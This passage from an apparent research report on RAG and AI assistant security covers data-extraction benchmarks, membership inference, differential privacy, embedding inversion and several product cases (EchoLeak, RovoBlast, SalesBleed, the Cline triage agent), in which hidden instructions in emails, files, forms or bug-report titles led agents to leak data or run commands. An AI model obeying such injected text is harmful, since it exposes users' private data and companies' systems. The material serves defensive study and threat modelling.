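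This is probably because the model drew on the retrieved text instead of its memory, which helps only if the retrieved text is harmless. When the knowledge base held another set of emails, GPT-Neo revealed 17 phone numbers from its training data, down from 27 without retrieval, but it also revealed 65 from the retrieved emails, for a total of 82. A company that adds private files to a model's knowledge base may therefore expose more private data overall, even if the model reveals less of its training data.

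### The 2026 extraction benchmark

Early studies used different data and measures, so their results were hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks against four defences under the same conditions. Their four datasets were the medical conversations, the Enron emails, questions about Harry Potter and an encyclopedia of Pokémon.

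The main retrieval measure is the number of distinct target items retrieved divided by the total number of items retrieved, including repeats. The table gives averages over the four datasets, with and without a threshold that discards passages not similar enough to the query.

| Attack | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| R-EB | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
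| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |

If 200 queries each retrieved ten items, a score of 60.9% would mean that 1,218 of the 2,000 retrieved items were distinct. That is about 1% of the 112,000 medical conversations in this benchmark but nearly all of the 1,300 Pokémon entries, so the score isn't the share of the knowledge base that the attacker obtained. It also counts items the retriever returned even if the generator didn't repeat them. IKEA's score can rise under the threshold because discarding passages also reduces the score's denominator.

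DGEA and R-EB build queries from calculations on embeddings. DGEA works well only if the attacker and the victim use the same embedding model, so keeping that choice secret gives some protection against it. IKEA and CopyBreak use natural-language queries and work about as well when the models differ as when they match.

The choice of defence also depends on the attack. A classifier that rejects suspicious queries stopped most open attempts to copy text, but it failed against IKEA, which asks ordinary-looking questions and obtains paraphrased information. Such classifiers may also work less well in languages other than English. Liu and colleagues cite one that blocked extraction prompts in English but left 7.5% leakage in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

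Raising the similarity threshold to 0.5 or more stopped nearly all retrieval by the attacks, but the system also missed many passages that legitimate users needed. Liu and colleagues report that, in earlier tests by Zeng and colleagues, a threshold lowered a score for overlap with reference answers from 0.39 to 0.13. A drop that large would make many assistants useless.

Another option is to rewrite the whole knowledge base, keeping the meaning but not the original wording. SAGE, a method for doing this, was the most effective defence at limiting what the generator reproduced. Qi and colleagues estimated that it would cost $217 for the medical conversations and $6,097 for the Enron emails, and take more than ten days for either. The price is modest for a company with valuable data, but the delay would be awkward if its documents change every day.

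How much private information leaks also depends on how the operator stores documents. The attacker got the least per token retrieved when documents were split into fixed-length passages, and much more from graph stores, because each graph entry is a compact fact with little surrounding text.

Qi and colleagues used generators from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more text than two smaller open models, apparently because they followed instructions better, so a more capable generator is not necessarily safer.

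### Facts can leak without copied wording

Preventing exact copying is easier than preventing disclosure. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removes any run of eight tokens matching a protected document. The attacker could ask three questions and adapt each one to the earlier answers. With Qwen3-8B as the generator, the filter reduced copying of 20-token passages from 72.5% of cases to zero. The attacker still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts, compared with 60.0% without the filter.

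These figures come from only 40 documents, and the model may have learned some of the facts in training. Recovery was 62.7% for Wikipedia articles but 24.4% for scientific papers, which the model was less likely to have memorised. Even so, a copying score of zero is poor evidence that a salary or a diagnosis is safe from leaking.

The attacker recovered 3.3% of the facts after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. A test with a single query could make the same system look almost secure, and 51 of the 118 papers in the survey allow the attacker only one query.

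Query limits slow bulk copying and give the operator time to notice it. If an account may ask 50 questions a day and each answer reveals ten new documents, copying 112,000 documents would take 224 days, or about 22 days with ten accounts. But this limit would not stop someone who needs three questions to learn one fact, and a limit of two would make the assistant nearly useless. Query limits don't delay permitted questions, but they lock out a busy employee as readily as an attacker.

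### Finding out whether a document is present

Membership inference can do harm even if the attacker learns none of the document's contents. If a clinic's assistant draws only on the records of people with a particular illness, confirming that someone's record is there reveals their diagnosis. The method also has legitimate uses, such as letting publishers check whether a company has indexed their articles without permission.

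Arzanipour and colleagues define the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the RAG system:

1. The challenger flips a fair coin.
2. If it lands on one side, the challenger chooses a knowledge base D and picks a document d* from inside it. If it lands on the other, the challenger chooses D and picks d* from outside it.
3. The attacker submits a query q.
4. The retriever fetches the top k documents from D, and the generator writes an answer y.
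5. The challenger gives the attacker q, y and d*.
6. The attacker guesses whether d* was in D, and wins if the guess is right.

Arzanipour and colleagues say a system has document-level membership privacy if no practical attacker's chance of winning differs by more than a negligible amount from one half, the chance of winning by random guessing.

The game is a weaker test than a real attack because the attacker sends one query and receives d* only afterwards. A real attacker would usually start with the document and write several questions about it, so a system could pass this test and still reveal membership in practice.

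### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a system's output. It works by adding randomness, so that the same output could plausibly have occurred without that record. A randomised system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two knowledge bases X and X′ that differ in one document, and for any set S of possible outputs:

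P[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and a smaller value gives more privacy. The number δ (delta) allows a small departure from that limit.

Suppose ε is 1, δ is 0 and the attacker starts with even odds that d* is present. Any given answer can be at most e ≈ 2.718 times as likely with the document as without it. After seeing the answer, the attacker's odds that the document is present are therefore at most 2.718 to 1:

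P(present | answer) ≤ e / (1 + e) = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 0.73

The definition also applies with X and X′ swapped, so the same limit holds when the attacker guesses that the document is absent. The attacker's guess is right at most about 73% of the time, whatever the answer.

Arzanipour and colleagues state a stricter limit, in which the attacker's rate of guessing "present" differs by at most δ between the two cases. This limit leaves out ε and doesn't follow from the definition, which allows rates of 73% and 27% when ε is 1 and δ is 0.

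The 73% limit applies to one answer, one document and an attacker who starts at even odds. Other conditions allow better guesses:

- With several answers, the values of ε can add up. Three answers at ε = 1 each raise the limit to 95%, and ten raise it above 99.99%.
- If five documents concern the same person, the limit for detecting whether that whole set is present is 99%.
- An attacker who already considers presence nine times as likely as absence could reach 96% certainty.

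The guarantee also covers only the system's output, so it does not protect the index from an administrator who can read it or an intruder who copies it.

Where the system adds the randomness is just as important. Arzanipour and colleagues describe adding noise to the similarity scores before the retriever picks the top k documents. This blurs the ranking, but it doesn't hide a document whose text the retriever then passes on. That text can appear in the retrieved set only if the document is in the store, so the probability without it is zero. With δ at 0, the formula then requires

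P(document retrieved) ≤ e × 0 + 0 = 0

The retriever could then never return the document, so noise in the ranking is not enough for strict differential privacy if the output includes the documents themselves. Liu and colleagues describe methods that instead randomise the generator's choice of words, using votes from separate runs.

Differential privacy makes it hard to answer questions that depend on a single document. If the assistant would give the right answer 1% of the time without the document that contains it, adding the document can raise that to at most 2.7% when ε is 1 and δ is 0. Differential privacy is therefore a reasonable choice for questions about patterns across many patient records, but a poor one for looking up one employee's remaining leave.

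Published systems often provide much weaker guarantees. Liu and colleagues cite Private-RAG, which answers hundreds of queries with a total ε of about 10 by retiring each document once it has used up its privacy budget. At that value, the formula's upper limit on an attacker's accuracy is above 99.99%. Actual attacks may be far less accurate than this limit, so tests are still informative. In another system they cite, differential privacy cut the accuracy of membership inference from 70.2% to 53.6%, and task accuracy fell by 2.6%. That loss of task accuracy is worthwhile if stronger attacks are no more accurate.

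### Turning embeddings back into text

Embeddings aren't a safe substitute for the text because they can reveal it, even though people can't read them. In embedding inversion, an attacker uses a model trained to reconstruct text from embeddings. The attacker doesn't need to query the assistant but does need the embeddings, perhaps from a stolen backup or a database with weak authentication. Bodea and colleagues call such misconfigured databases an overlooked risk.

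Most indexes store the text beside the embeddings, so an intruder often does not need to invert them to read it. Encrypting the embeddings achieves little if that text remains readable, but Bodea and colleagues found no work on protecting it. Inversion matters more when a company keeps its documents in-house but sends the embeddings to an outside search service.

Encryption can make inversion much harder. Liu and colleagues cite a method that scrambles embeddings while preserving the distances between them, so similarity search still works. The method reduced the overlap between reconstructed and original text from 83 to 12 on a scale of 100. But anyone who holds the scrambled embeddings can still use those distances to see which documents resemble each other.

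Homomorphic encryption lets software calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It can hide more from the search service, but takes far more computation than the same search on unencrypted numbers. Even then, the order in which a server visits entries can reveal how an index is organised. One defence that Liu and colleagues cite reduced an observer's recovery of the links in an index from 18.3% to 6.8%, but the retriever also missed more relevant documents.

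Ordinary disk encryption adds much less overhead and protects the data on a stolen drive. It doesn't protect against someone who logs in to the database with a valid password, because the database decrypts the data for them. None of these methods stops the assistant from quoting a stored passage in its answer.

Deleted documents can also leak. Some databases only mark an embedding as deleted and leave it in place until someone rebuilds the index. *Ghost Vectors*, which Liu and colleagues cite, reconstructed text from these leftover embeddings. Its defence, which changes the encryption keys, cut the overlap with the original text from 0.207 to zero. On clinical notes, the attack scored only 0.009 before any defence because the inversion model handled medical language badly, so a model trained on medical text might recover much more. Operators who promise to erase someone's data should check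 that the database has removed the embeddings as well as the documents.

### How well have researchers tested the defences?

Only 24% of the papers that Bodea and colleagues reviewed discuss practical matters such as delay or computing power. None of the five papers that proposed differential privacy for stored documents considered either. Access control was among the most frequently proposed defences but scored only 0.17 out of 1 for maturity, which reflects whether papers shared code, used several datasets and discussed deployment. That score covers only research on RAG; database engineers have used permission checks for decades, and reading a label takes little time compared with running a language model.

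Reported success rates may also be unreliable. Of the 118 papers in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 108 reported that their defence improved protection, but the designers had nearly always tested it themselves. Only 21 used the disclosure or reconstruction of protected content as their main measure. Many of the others tested on public question-answering datasets, which contain few secrets.

There is also little evidence about combining defences. Bodea and colleagues found no experiments on this in papers up to July 2025. Liu and colleagues have since tried some combinations with Qwen3-8B and the three-question attacker. The copying filter alone left 48.3% of the hidden facts recoverable, and adding a permission filter lowered that to 22.5%. Using both filters with an instruction to summarise gave 27.5%, but with 40 documents, the difference between 22.5% and 27.5% could easily be due to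 chance.

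## Which weaknesses have been found in deployed products?

Researchers usually test attacks on RAG systems they have built themselves. A commercial assistant has more layers of protection, but it can also access a company's real files.

Reports about commercial products often don't clearly distinguish tests from attacks. In a demonstration, researchers trigger a flaw in a product using their own accounts and data. The evidence is stronger when the vendor confirms the flaw, usually by fixing it. But a confirmed flaw may never have harmed anyone, and only evidence of an attack on a real victim can show that someone used it. Among six well-documented cases from 2024 to 2026, only one involved an attack by someone other than a researcher.

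### A colleague's document in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from the emails and files they can open. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studies what a dishonest employee could do to it. The attacker can save a document to the company's shared drive and share it with colleagues, but can't open the victim's other files.

In the team's fictional company, a saleswoman writes a false sales report because she wants the company to pull out of a region. The false figures alone weren't enough, because Copilot presented her report and the genuine one together, with links to both, which would probably have made the sales director suspicious. The attack worked once her report also contained instructions that made Copilot ignore the genuine one. Other versions of the attack removed the source links from the answer, or kept influencing answers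 after someone had deleted the document.

The document crossed the boundary between the store and the context. The attacker needed only permission to share a file, which nearly every employee has. RoyChowdhury and colleagues criticise vendors for concentrating on attackers outside the company. It is unclear whether Microsoft changed Copilot in response, and the product has changed a great deal since 2024, so the study is better evidence of how such a flaw arises than of how Copilot behaves now.

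### An email from outside the company

The security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a weakness that outsiders could exploit, in the same product. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who can only send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files and follow the email's hidden instructions. It could then put private information into its answer in a form that made the employee's own software send that information out.

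The attack was harmful because Copilot could read everything the employee could read, and the chat window loaded some outside content automatically. It got past the defenses Microsoft had already installed, which were a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved sites.

People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The attack still works only if the victim uses Copilot and Copilot retrieves the email.

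Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June, and customers didn't have to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both used the same scoring system, so a small difference in severity between two products may depend more on who scored the flaws than on how serious they are.

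EchoLeak was a confirmed flaw in a live product, but only researchers appear to have exploited it. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft found no evidence of attacks on customers, so their wording is too strong when they call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone "weaponized" prompt injection to steal data from a production system.

### Two ways into Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an assistant that searches Atlassian's workplace products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores internal pages. It can also connect to email and file services from other companies. In August 2026, two security firms published separate ways to make Rovo send private data to an outsider.

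Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack that began when a signed-in employee clicked a link. Rovo treated text from the link as if the employee had typed it, so the attacker's text entered through the query rather than the knowledge base. Rovo then searched with the employee's permissions and could send what it found to an outside server. In the tests, this included a private key from a Confluence page. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July and paid a $6,000 reward, according to The Hacker News (2026).

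The other attack came through a document. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an employee who uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo does so, but also sends tickets and internal pages to the attacker. The attack worked because Rovo could open web addresses without asking for approval. Switching off web search for the whole organisation didn't remove that ability, though an administrator could easily have thought it did.

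PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May and received a case number two days later. It followed up twice, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August, 74 days after its first report. The Hacker News found no confirmation of a fix as of 8 August and noted that neither disclosure explains whether the July repair affected this second route. Nobody else had publicly reproduced the web-search result, so the evidence for it comes only from PromptArmor's tests.

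Customers have limited control over Rovo because Atlassian runs the service and switches it on by default for its paid business plans. Administrators can block it for individual products, but on a site with several Jira products, search and chat stay available until they block Rovo for every Jira product.

### A public form in Salesforce Agentforce

Companies use Salesforce to keep records of customers and possible sales, and its Agentforce product lets AI agents work with those records. Many companies put a form on their website where anyone can ask to be contacted. The form creates a record automatically, so a stranger without an account can add text to the data the agent works with.

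Researchers at Zenity Labs used this form in an attack they named SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an agent followed instructions in a submitted record when it later processed that record during normal work. The agent had permission to query other records, which gave it access to customer names and deal sizes, and a gap in Salesforce's filter for outside links let the data out. Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September.

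This was at least the third such disclosure about Agentforce in about a year. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw called ForcedLeak, which another firm had found through the same kind of form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another Agentforce flaw, from April 2026, and a similar one in a Microsoft Copilot product, where the attack also began with a form. The vendors patched both April flaws.

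The August fix repaired the link filter but didn't stop strangers from writing text that an agent will read. That would have been hard to prevent because the form is meant to collect text from strangers.

### A bug report and an unauthorised release

Cline is a coding assistant that developers install on their own computers. In December 2025 the company behind it set up an AI agent, based on Claude, to sort the bug reports on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. An attacker could therefore get the agent to run commands by putting instructions in the title of a report. That machine was not fully isolated from the software that published new versions of Cline, so the attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing them.

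The researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline's *Post-mortem* admits that nobody acted on the report until Khan made it public on 9 February. The company then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used the exposed credential to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

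The altered version was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. That is close to what ordinary traffic would produce, since the package had about 90,000 downloads a week:

90,000 × 8 / 168 ≈ 4,300

People and automated systems were already downloading the package, so the attacker didn't need to lure anyone. The damage was small only because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Cline found no sign that the attacker had taken users' data.

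This is the closest of the six cases to confirmed criminal use, but nobody has publicly identified the attacker or the motive. There is also some doubt about how the attacker got the credential, because The Hacker News treats the prompt injection as established, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes it only as reported. Khan tested the weakness on a copy of the project and denies attacking the real one.

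Cline no longer uses AI to sort bug reports, and any future automation of this kind will be unable to run commands. It has also replaced its long-lived publishing credentials. It now tests whether old credentials still work instead of relying on a management page, which had wrongly shown that none were active. Neither of these last two changes involves AI, but either could have prevented the release after the injection flaw became public.

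### Causes that recur

| Case | Entry point | Consequence | Strength of evidence | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfusedPilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Document from a colleague | False answers, or answers without sources | Researchers' demonstration | Unconfirmed |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email from a stranger | Loss of private files and messages | Flaw confirmed by the vendor | Fixed in May 2025 |
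| RovoBlast, Atlassian Rovo | Link that an employee clicks | Loss of internal pages and tickets | Flaw confirmed by the vendor | Fixed on 8 July 2026 |
| Document attack, Atlassian Rovo | Uploaded file | Loss of internal pages and tickets | Researchers' demonstration | Unconfirmed as of 8 August 2026 |
| SalesBleed, Salesforce Agentforce | Public web form | Loss of customer records | Flaw confirmed by the vendor | Fixed on 18 August 2026 |
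| Cline | Title of a public bug report | Unauthorised software release | Attack by an unknown person | Agent removed on 9 February 2026, credential revoked on 17 February |

In every case, the model acted on text from someone who had no authority to instruct it. The text arrived through ordinary business channels, most of which a company can't close without giving up something it needs.

The attackers also didn't have to break the permission system, because Copilot and Rovo fetched only what the victim could already open. The four data thefts fit Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. ConfusedPilot's false answers fall outside the trifecta because they can lead a director to make a bad decision without any data leaving the system.

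Data often escaped through a channel that the designers had overlooked or trusted. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service, and Rovo could open web pages even after an administrator had turned off web search. In SearchLeak, another Varonis finding, the assistant had no internet access of its own, but data still escaped through trusted services and the user's browser. Anyone who keeps a list of approved destinations therefore has to check whether each service on it will forward data to another.

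Vendors can block a route for leaking data faster than they can make a model ignore injected instructions, which helps explain why Agentforce needed repeated repairs. Blocking the route protects customers from the published attack, but it is only weak evidence that the next researcher won't find another route.

### Are criminals using it?

Criminals are experimenting with indirect prompt injection, but there is little public evidence that they are succeeding. The best evidence on what they are building comes from Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report on closed criminal forums. The security company found people advertising tools that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

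An advertised price doesn't show that anyone has bought the tool or that it works. Proofpoint doubts whether an AI agent would read the hidden text in one sample PDF, because of where the seller had put it. Proofpoint describes the methods as experimental but expects companies to encounter them soon. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still noted that Proofpoint had not established that the methods were widely used.

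Proofpoint also speculates that criminals haven't moved faster because tricking people still works very well, so they have little reason to learn a new method. If that is right, better defences against ordinary phishing could push more criminals toward attacking AI assistants.

Some injections are already on live websites. Proofpoint cites a scam page, documented in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, that contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve an advertisement. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites designed to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Because these were real attempts by people with something to gain, they are stronger evidence of criminal intent than a forum advertisement. However, hidden text on a page doesn't prove that any agent obeyed it.

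Google searched more systematically, using an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. It looked for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge their purpose, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches came from articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and requests for AI systems to stay away. Google found only a few aimed at stealing data, and those were crude.

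Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but no count was published, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The search also left out most social media, private email and company files, and it could easily miss an injection written to resemble normal business text, as the one in EchoLeak was. It therefore gives a fair picture of crude attempts on the open web but very little information about skilled attackers who choose their victims.

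### Why are there so few recorded incidents?

Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' votes put prompt injection first on OWASP's list, but that it would not have made the top ten on incident records alone. OWASP says this is because companies fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the low count reflects intensive and successful defence, and companies would be wrong to relax because of it.

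The number of recorded incidents depends on more than the strength of defences:

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share recorded as injection

Very different situations can therefore produce the same count. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Explanation | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people try | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
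| Defences stop nearly all attempts | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Most successes go unnoticed or get another label | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |

OWASP's explanation, in the second row, is plausible for large companies with experienced security teams. But researchers got past the protections of Microsoft and Salesforce, which counts somewhat against this explanation. It also doesn't explain why the databases contain so few incidents at companies with weak defences.

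Google's search supports the first row, at least for the open web. It counted injections whether or not they worked, so good defences can't explain why so few of the pages it found contained a serious attack.

The third row also has some support. In PromptArmor's test of Rovo, an employee who reopened the chat saw the ticket suggestions but no trace of the theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The stolen data could leave from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have seen no sign of the theft in its own network logs. These cases show that a theft could go unnoticed, but they don't show that many thefts have.

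Databases also differ in what they count. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, covers the flaws that researchers found in Copilot and Agentforce in April. The entry's AI-generated summary calls them "incidents", though it describes a discovery followed by patches. A database that counts such discoveries partly measures how much effort researchers put into finding flaws. For example, Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026.

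On present evidence, the count on the open web is probably low mainly because there have been few serious attempts. For email and shared documents, nobody has published enough evidence to choose between the explanations.

Vendors could settle much of this by publishing the number of attempted attacks, including failed ones. An email provider could search a sample of stored messages for injections, have people check the matches, and report the rate per million. A very low rate would favour the first row, while a high rate would leave the other two rows. The search would have to include older messages and use updated detectors, because counting only what the filter blocked at the time would miss every attack that got through.

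Decoys could then help distinguish good defence from poor detection. A company can place an invented password or customer record where its assistant could find it but no employee has a reason to use it. If an outsider tries the password, the data has leaked, even if the assistant's logs look normal. Many attempted attacks but few triggered decoys would support OWASP's explanation. So would a higher rate of theft at companies with weaker defences, if all the companies compared receive similar numbers of malicious messages.

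When a vendor fixes a flaw, it could search its old logs for signs of the same attack and publish how far back those logs go. Microsoft's statement that it found no evidence of EchoLeak attacks would be more informative with that detail. Incident databases could record an attack's method and outcome in separate fields. The Cline case would then count as both a prompt injection and an unauthorised release, with the method marked as unconfirmed until someone establishes how the attacker got the credential.

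## How is the map drawn for one deployment, and what does it miss?

A company has to decide what to protect before vendors publish better counts of attacks. It can start from its own system, because it can find out who writes to each store and what each tool can do.

In this example, a fictional company sells home internet routers. Its help-desk assistant searches past support tickets and internal repair manuals, keeps notes from earlier cases, looks up customers and emails replies. The assistant handles only text, and another company hosts its language model.

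### Following the text

A typical case goes like this:

1. A customer describes a problem in a form on the public website. Once a member of staff closes the ticket, software adds it to an index.
2. Engineers write manuals on an internal site, and software adds them to a second index.
3. For each new ticket, a member of staff asks the assistant to deal with it. The retriever searches both indexes and the memory.
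4. Assembly software sends the ticket, the retrieved passages and the operator's instructions to the cloud model.
5. The model may ask to look up the customer. The company's software runs the lookup, adds the record to the context and calls the model again.
6. The model writes a reply, and the email tool sends it.
7. The model saves a short note about the case in a memory that all support staff share.

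A stranger's text enters at step 1 and can influence every step from 3 onwards, so the diagram needs to show where text travels as well as which components exist.

At step 4 the text leaves the company. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the customer hands over data and gets back an answer, along with the provider's claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used. The company can remove personal details before sending the text and sign a contract with the provider. It can't do anything similar at the boundary between instructions and data, because current models have no point where software could enforce that boundary.

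| Store | Who can write to it | Who can read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket index | Anyone who fills in the form; support staff, through their replies | Support staff and the retriever |
| Manual index | Engineers and administrators | Support staff and the retriever |
| Memory | The model, using text from any earlier case | The retriever, in every later case |
| Customer database | Sales and billing software; customers, when they edit their own details | Support staff and the lookup tool |
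| Logs | The assistant's software, which copies each context | Security staff and administrators |

The customer database is easy to misjudge because it belongs to the company, but customers can type into some of its fields. A lookup can therefore bring an outsider's text into the context. Replies also give customers indirect access to any store whose text reaches the context.

Tools need a separate list, which compares what each task requires with what the tool could do under a careless setup.

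| Tool | What the task requires | What a careless setup would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Customer lookup | Reading the name, router model and warranty date of the person who sent the ticket | Reading, changing or deleting any customer's record |
| Email | Sending one reply to the address on the ticket | Writing to anyone, with attachments |
| Search | Reading closed tickets and approved manuals | Reading open tickets and manuals that contain passwords |
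| Memory | Saving a short note about the repair | Saving any text for use in every later case |

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives similar examples. In one, a tool meant only to read a database connects through an account that can also add, change and delete records. In another, a tool that should open one user's documents uses an account that can open everyone's. An engineer therefore has to check the account behind each tool, since a tool name like "customer lookup" doesn't show what the account can do.

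### The main table

The two lists provide most of what the engineer needs for the map. The last column uses ATLAS's grades where one fits. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in research, and a "demonstrated" technique as one that has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system. Only "realized" requires a real incident. Cunningham's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes a filter for these grades in ATLAS.

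| Entry point | Stage | Attacker capability | Property at risk | Existing control | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket with false repair advice | Ingestion and retrieval | Resource control, through the form | Integrity | Only closed tickets enter the index | Demonstrated |
| Ticket with hidden instructions | Generation | Resource control, through the form | Integrity, confidentiality | Provider's training against injection | Demonstrated |
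| False or altered manual | Ingestion and retrieval | Resource control, with an employee's account | Integrity | An editor approves changes | Demonstrated |
| Note saved from a malicious ticket | Memory | Resource control, through the form | Integrity, confidentiality | None | Demonstrated |
| Customer lookup | Tool call | Resource control, through the form | Confidentiality | Read-only account | Demonstrated |
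| Email reply | Tool call | Resource control, through the form | Confidentiality | Software fills in the recipient | Realized |
| Series of tickets that draws out internal text | Retrieval and answer | Query access | Confidentiality | None | Demonstrated |
| Backdoored embedding model | Training | Model or training data control | Integrity | Fixed version from a known publisher | Laboratory studies |
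| Endless tool calls | Tool loop | Resource control, or no attacker at all | Availability | Limit of ten passes | Sixth on OWASP's list |
| Data at the model provider | Generation | Access to the provider's systems | Confidentiality | Contract | Not graded |

The ticket rows closely match an ATLAS technique called Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application. MITRE names service desks and ticketing systems among the technique's targets, and warns that the injected text may stay in a company's systems for a long time and affect several users and AI tools.

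A grade reflects the best evidence for a technique anywhere, so it doesn't measure the help desk's own exposure. "Realized" in the email row means somebody has stolen data through an agent's tools, perhaps from a system with much weaker controls. The company didn't need attack statistics to discover that two rows have no control.

### Applying the published filter

An engineer who builds such a table from memory will forget some risks. The engineer can check the table against the catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues, which has 41 entries and a filter that selects the relevant risks. The engineer describes the deployment by six properties, and the value of each property can eliminate a risk, mitigate it (make it less likely), aggravate it (increase its impact) or add an attack surface. Risks that none of these values affect keep the label "normal".

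| Property | Possible values | Help desk | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG type | Textual, graph, multimodal | Textual | Eliminates R17, R24, R25, R29 and R39 |
| Ingestion source | Internal, authenticated, open | Open | None |
| Network exposure | Isolated, internal, public | Public | None |
| Memory | Yes, no | Yes | None |
| Model location | On premises, cloud, hybrid | Cloud | Aggravates R2, R6 and R7 |
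| Carries out actions | Yes, no | Yes | Adds the surface S-ORCH |

R17 is the poisoning of a knowledge graph, and the other four eliminated risks need images or other non-text content. That leaves

41 − 1 − 4 = 36

risks. Three of these are aggravated because an outside provider processes the data. They all concern confidentiality and include the extraction of stored text (R2).

The engineer can rerun the filter to see what a different design would change:

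| Design | Risks that remain | Mitigated | Aggravated |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 36 | 0 | 3 |
| Internal documents only | 36 | 4 | 3 |
| No memory | 35 | 0 | 3 |
| Internal documents only and no memory | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| Model on the company's own servers | 36 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting the assistant to internal documents mitigates four risks, including corpus poisoning (R8), while removing the memory eliminates only R16. Counting risks is a poor way to compare these changes because it gives a minor risk the same weight as a disastrous one. Dropping public tickets would prevent strangers from planting documents in the index, which probably matters more than its count as a single risk suggests, but it would also remove the assistant's record of past repairs.

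The filter's six properties allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 324 combinations but produce only 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 different outcomes, because the filter treats authenticated and open ingestion the same, as it does internal and public networks, and cloud and hybrid models. If the company made customers log in before they could submit a ticket, the result would stay the same, although a login would help staff trace and block an attacker.

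Each property also takes one value for the whole system, but the help desk's tickets are open and its manuals are internal. "Open" is the safer single value. Running the filter once for each store would be more informative, because it would show that the four mitigated risks are still fully present for tickets.

Even the label "textual" needs checking, because customers often attach screenshots, and MITRE lists hiding instructions in images as one way to get text into a help desk. If software extracts the words from a screenshot, the system still counts as textual, but an attacker can insert instructions through the image. If the company later installed a model that embeds images directly, the four multimodal risks would be added back, raising the total to 40.

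Some of the remaining 36, including conflicts between retrieved passages (R34) and hidden advertising in answers (R35), have no mitigation in the catalogue. Defences may still exist elsewhere. TrustRAG, for example, tries to resolve conflicts between passages. A mitigation in the catalogue may never have been tested, because Nouyep and colleagues accept logical deduction as one of five kinds of evidence for it. They tag each link with its source, so an engineer can find out which links rest on an experiment.

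### Filling in the tool rows

Giving the assistant tools adds the S-ORCH surface to its profile but adds no risks, because the catalogue lists no attacks on that surface. The filter therefore gives the same total of 36 whether the assistant can email customer data to strangers or only display answers to staff. The engineer has to fill in the S-ORCH rows from OWASP and ATLAS.

OWASP's entry on excessive agency suggests three questions about each tool: whether the assistant needs it, whether its account can do more than the task requires, and whether it acts without approval. The lookup tool's account has too much access if it can open every customer's record, and the email tool acts without approval if it sends replies that nobody has read.

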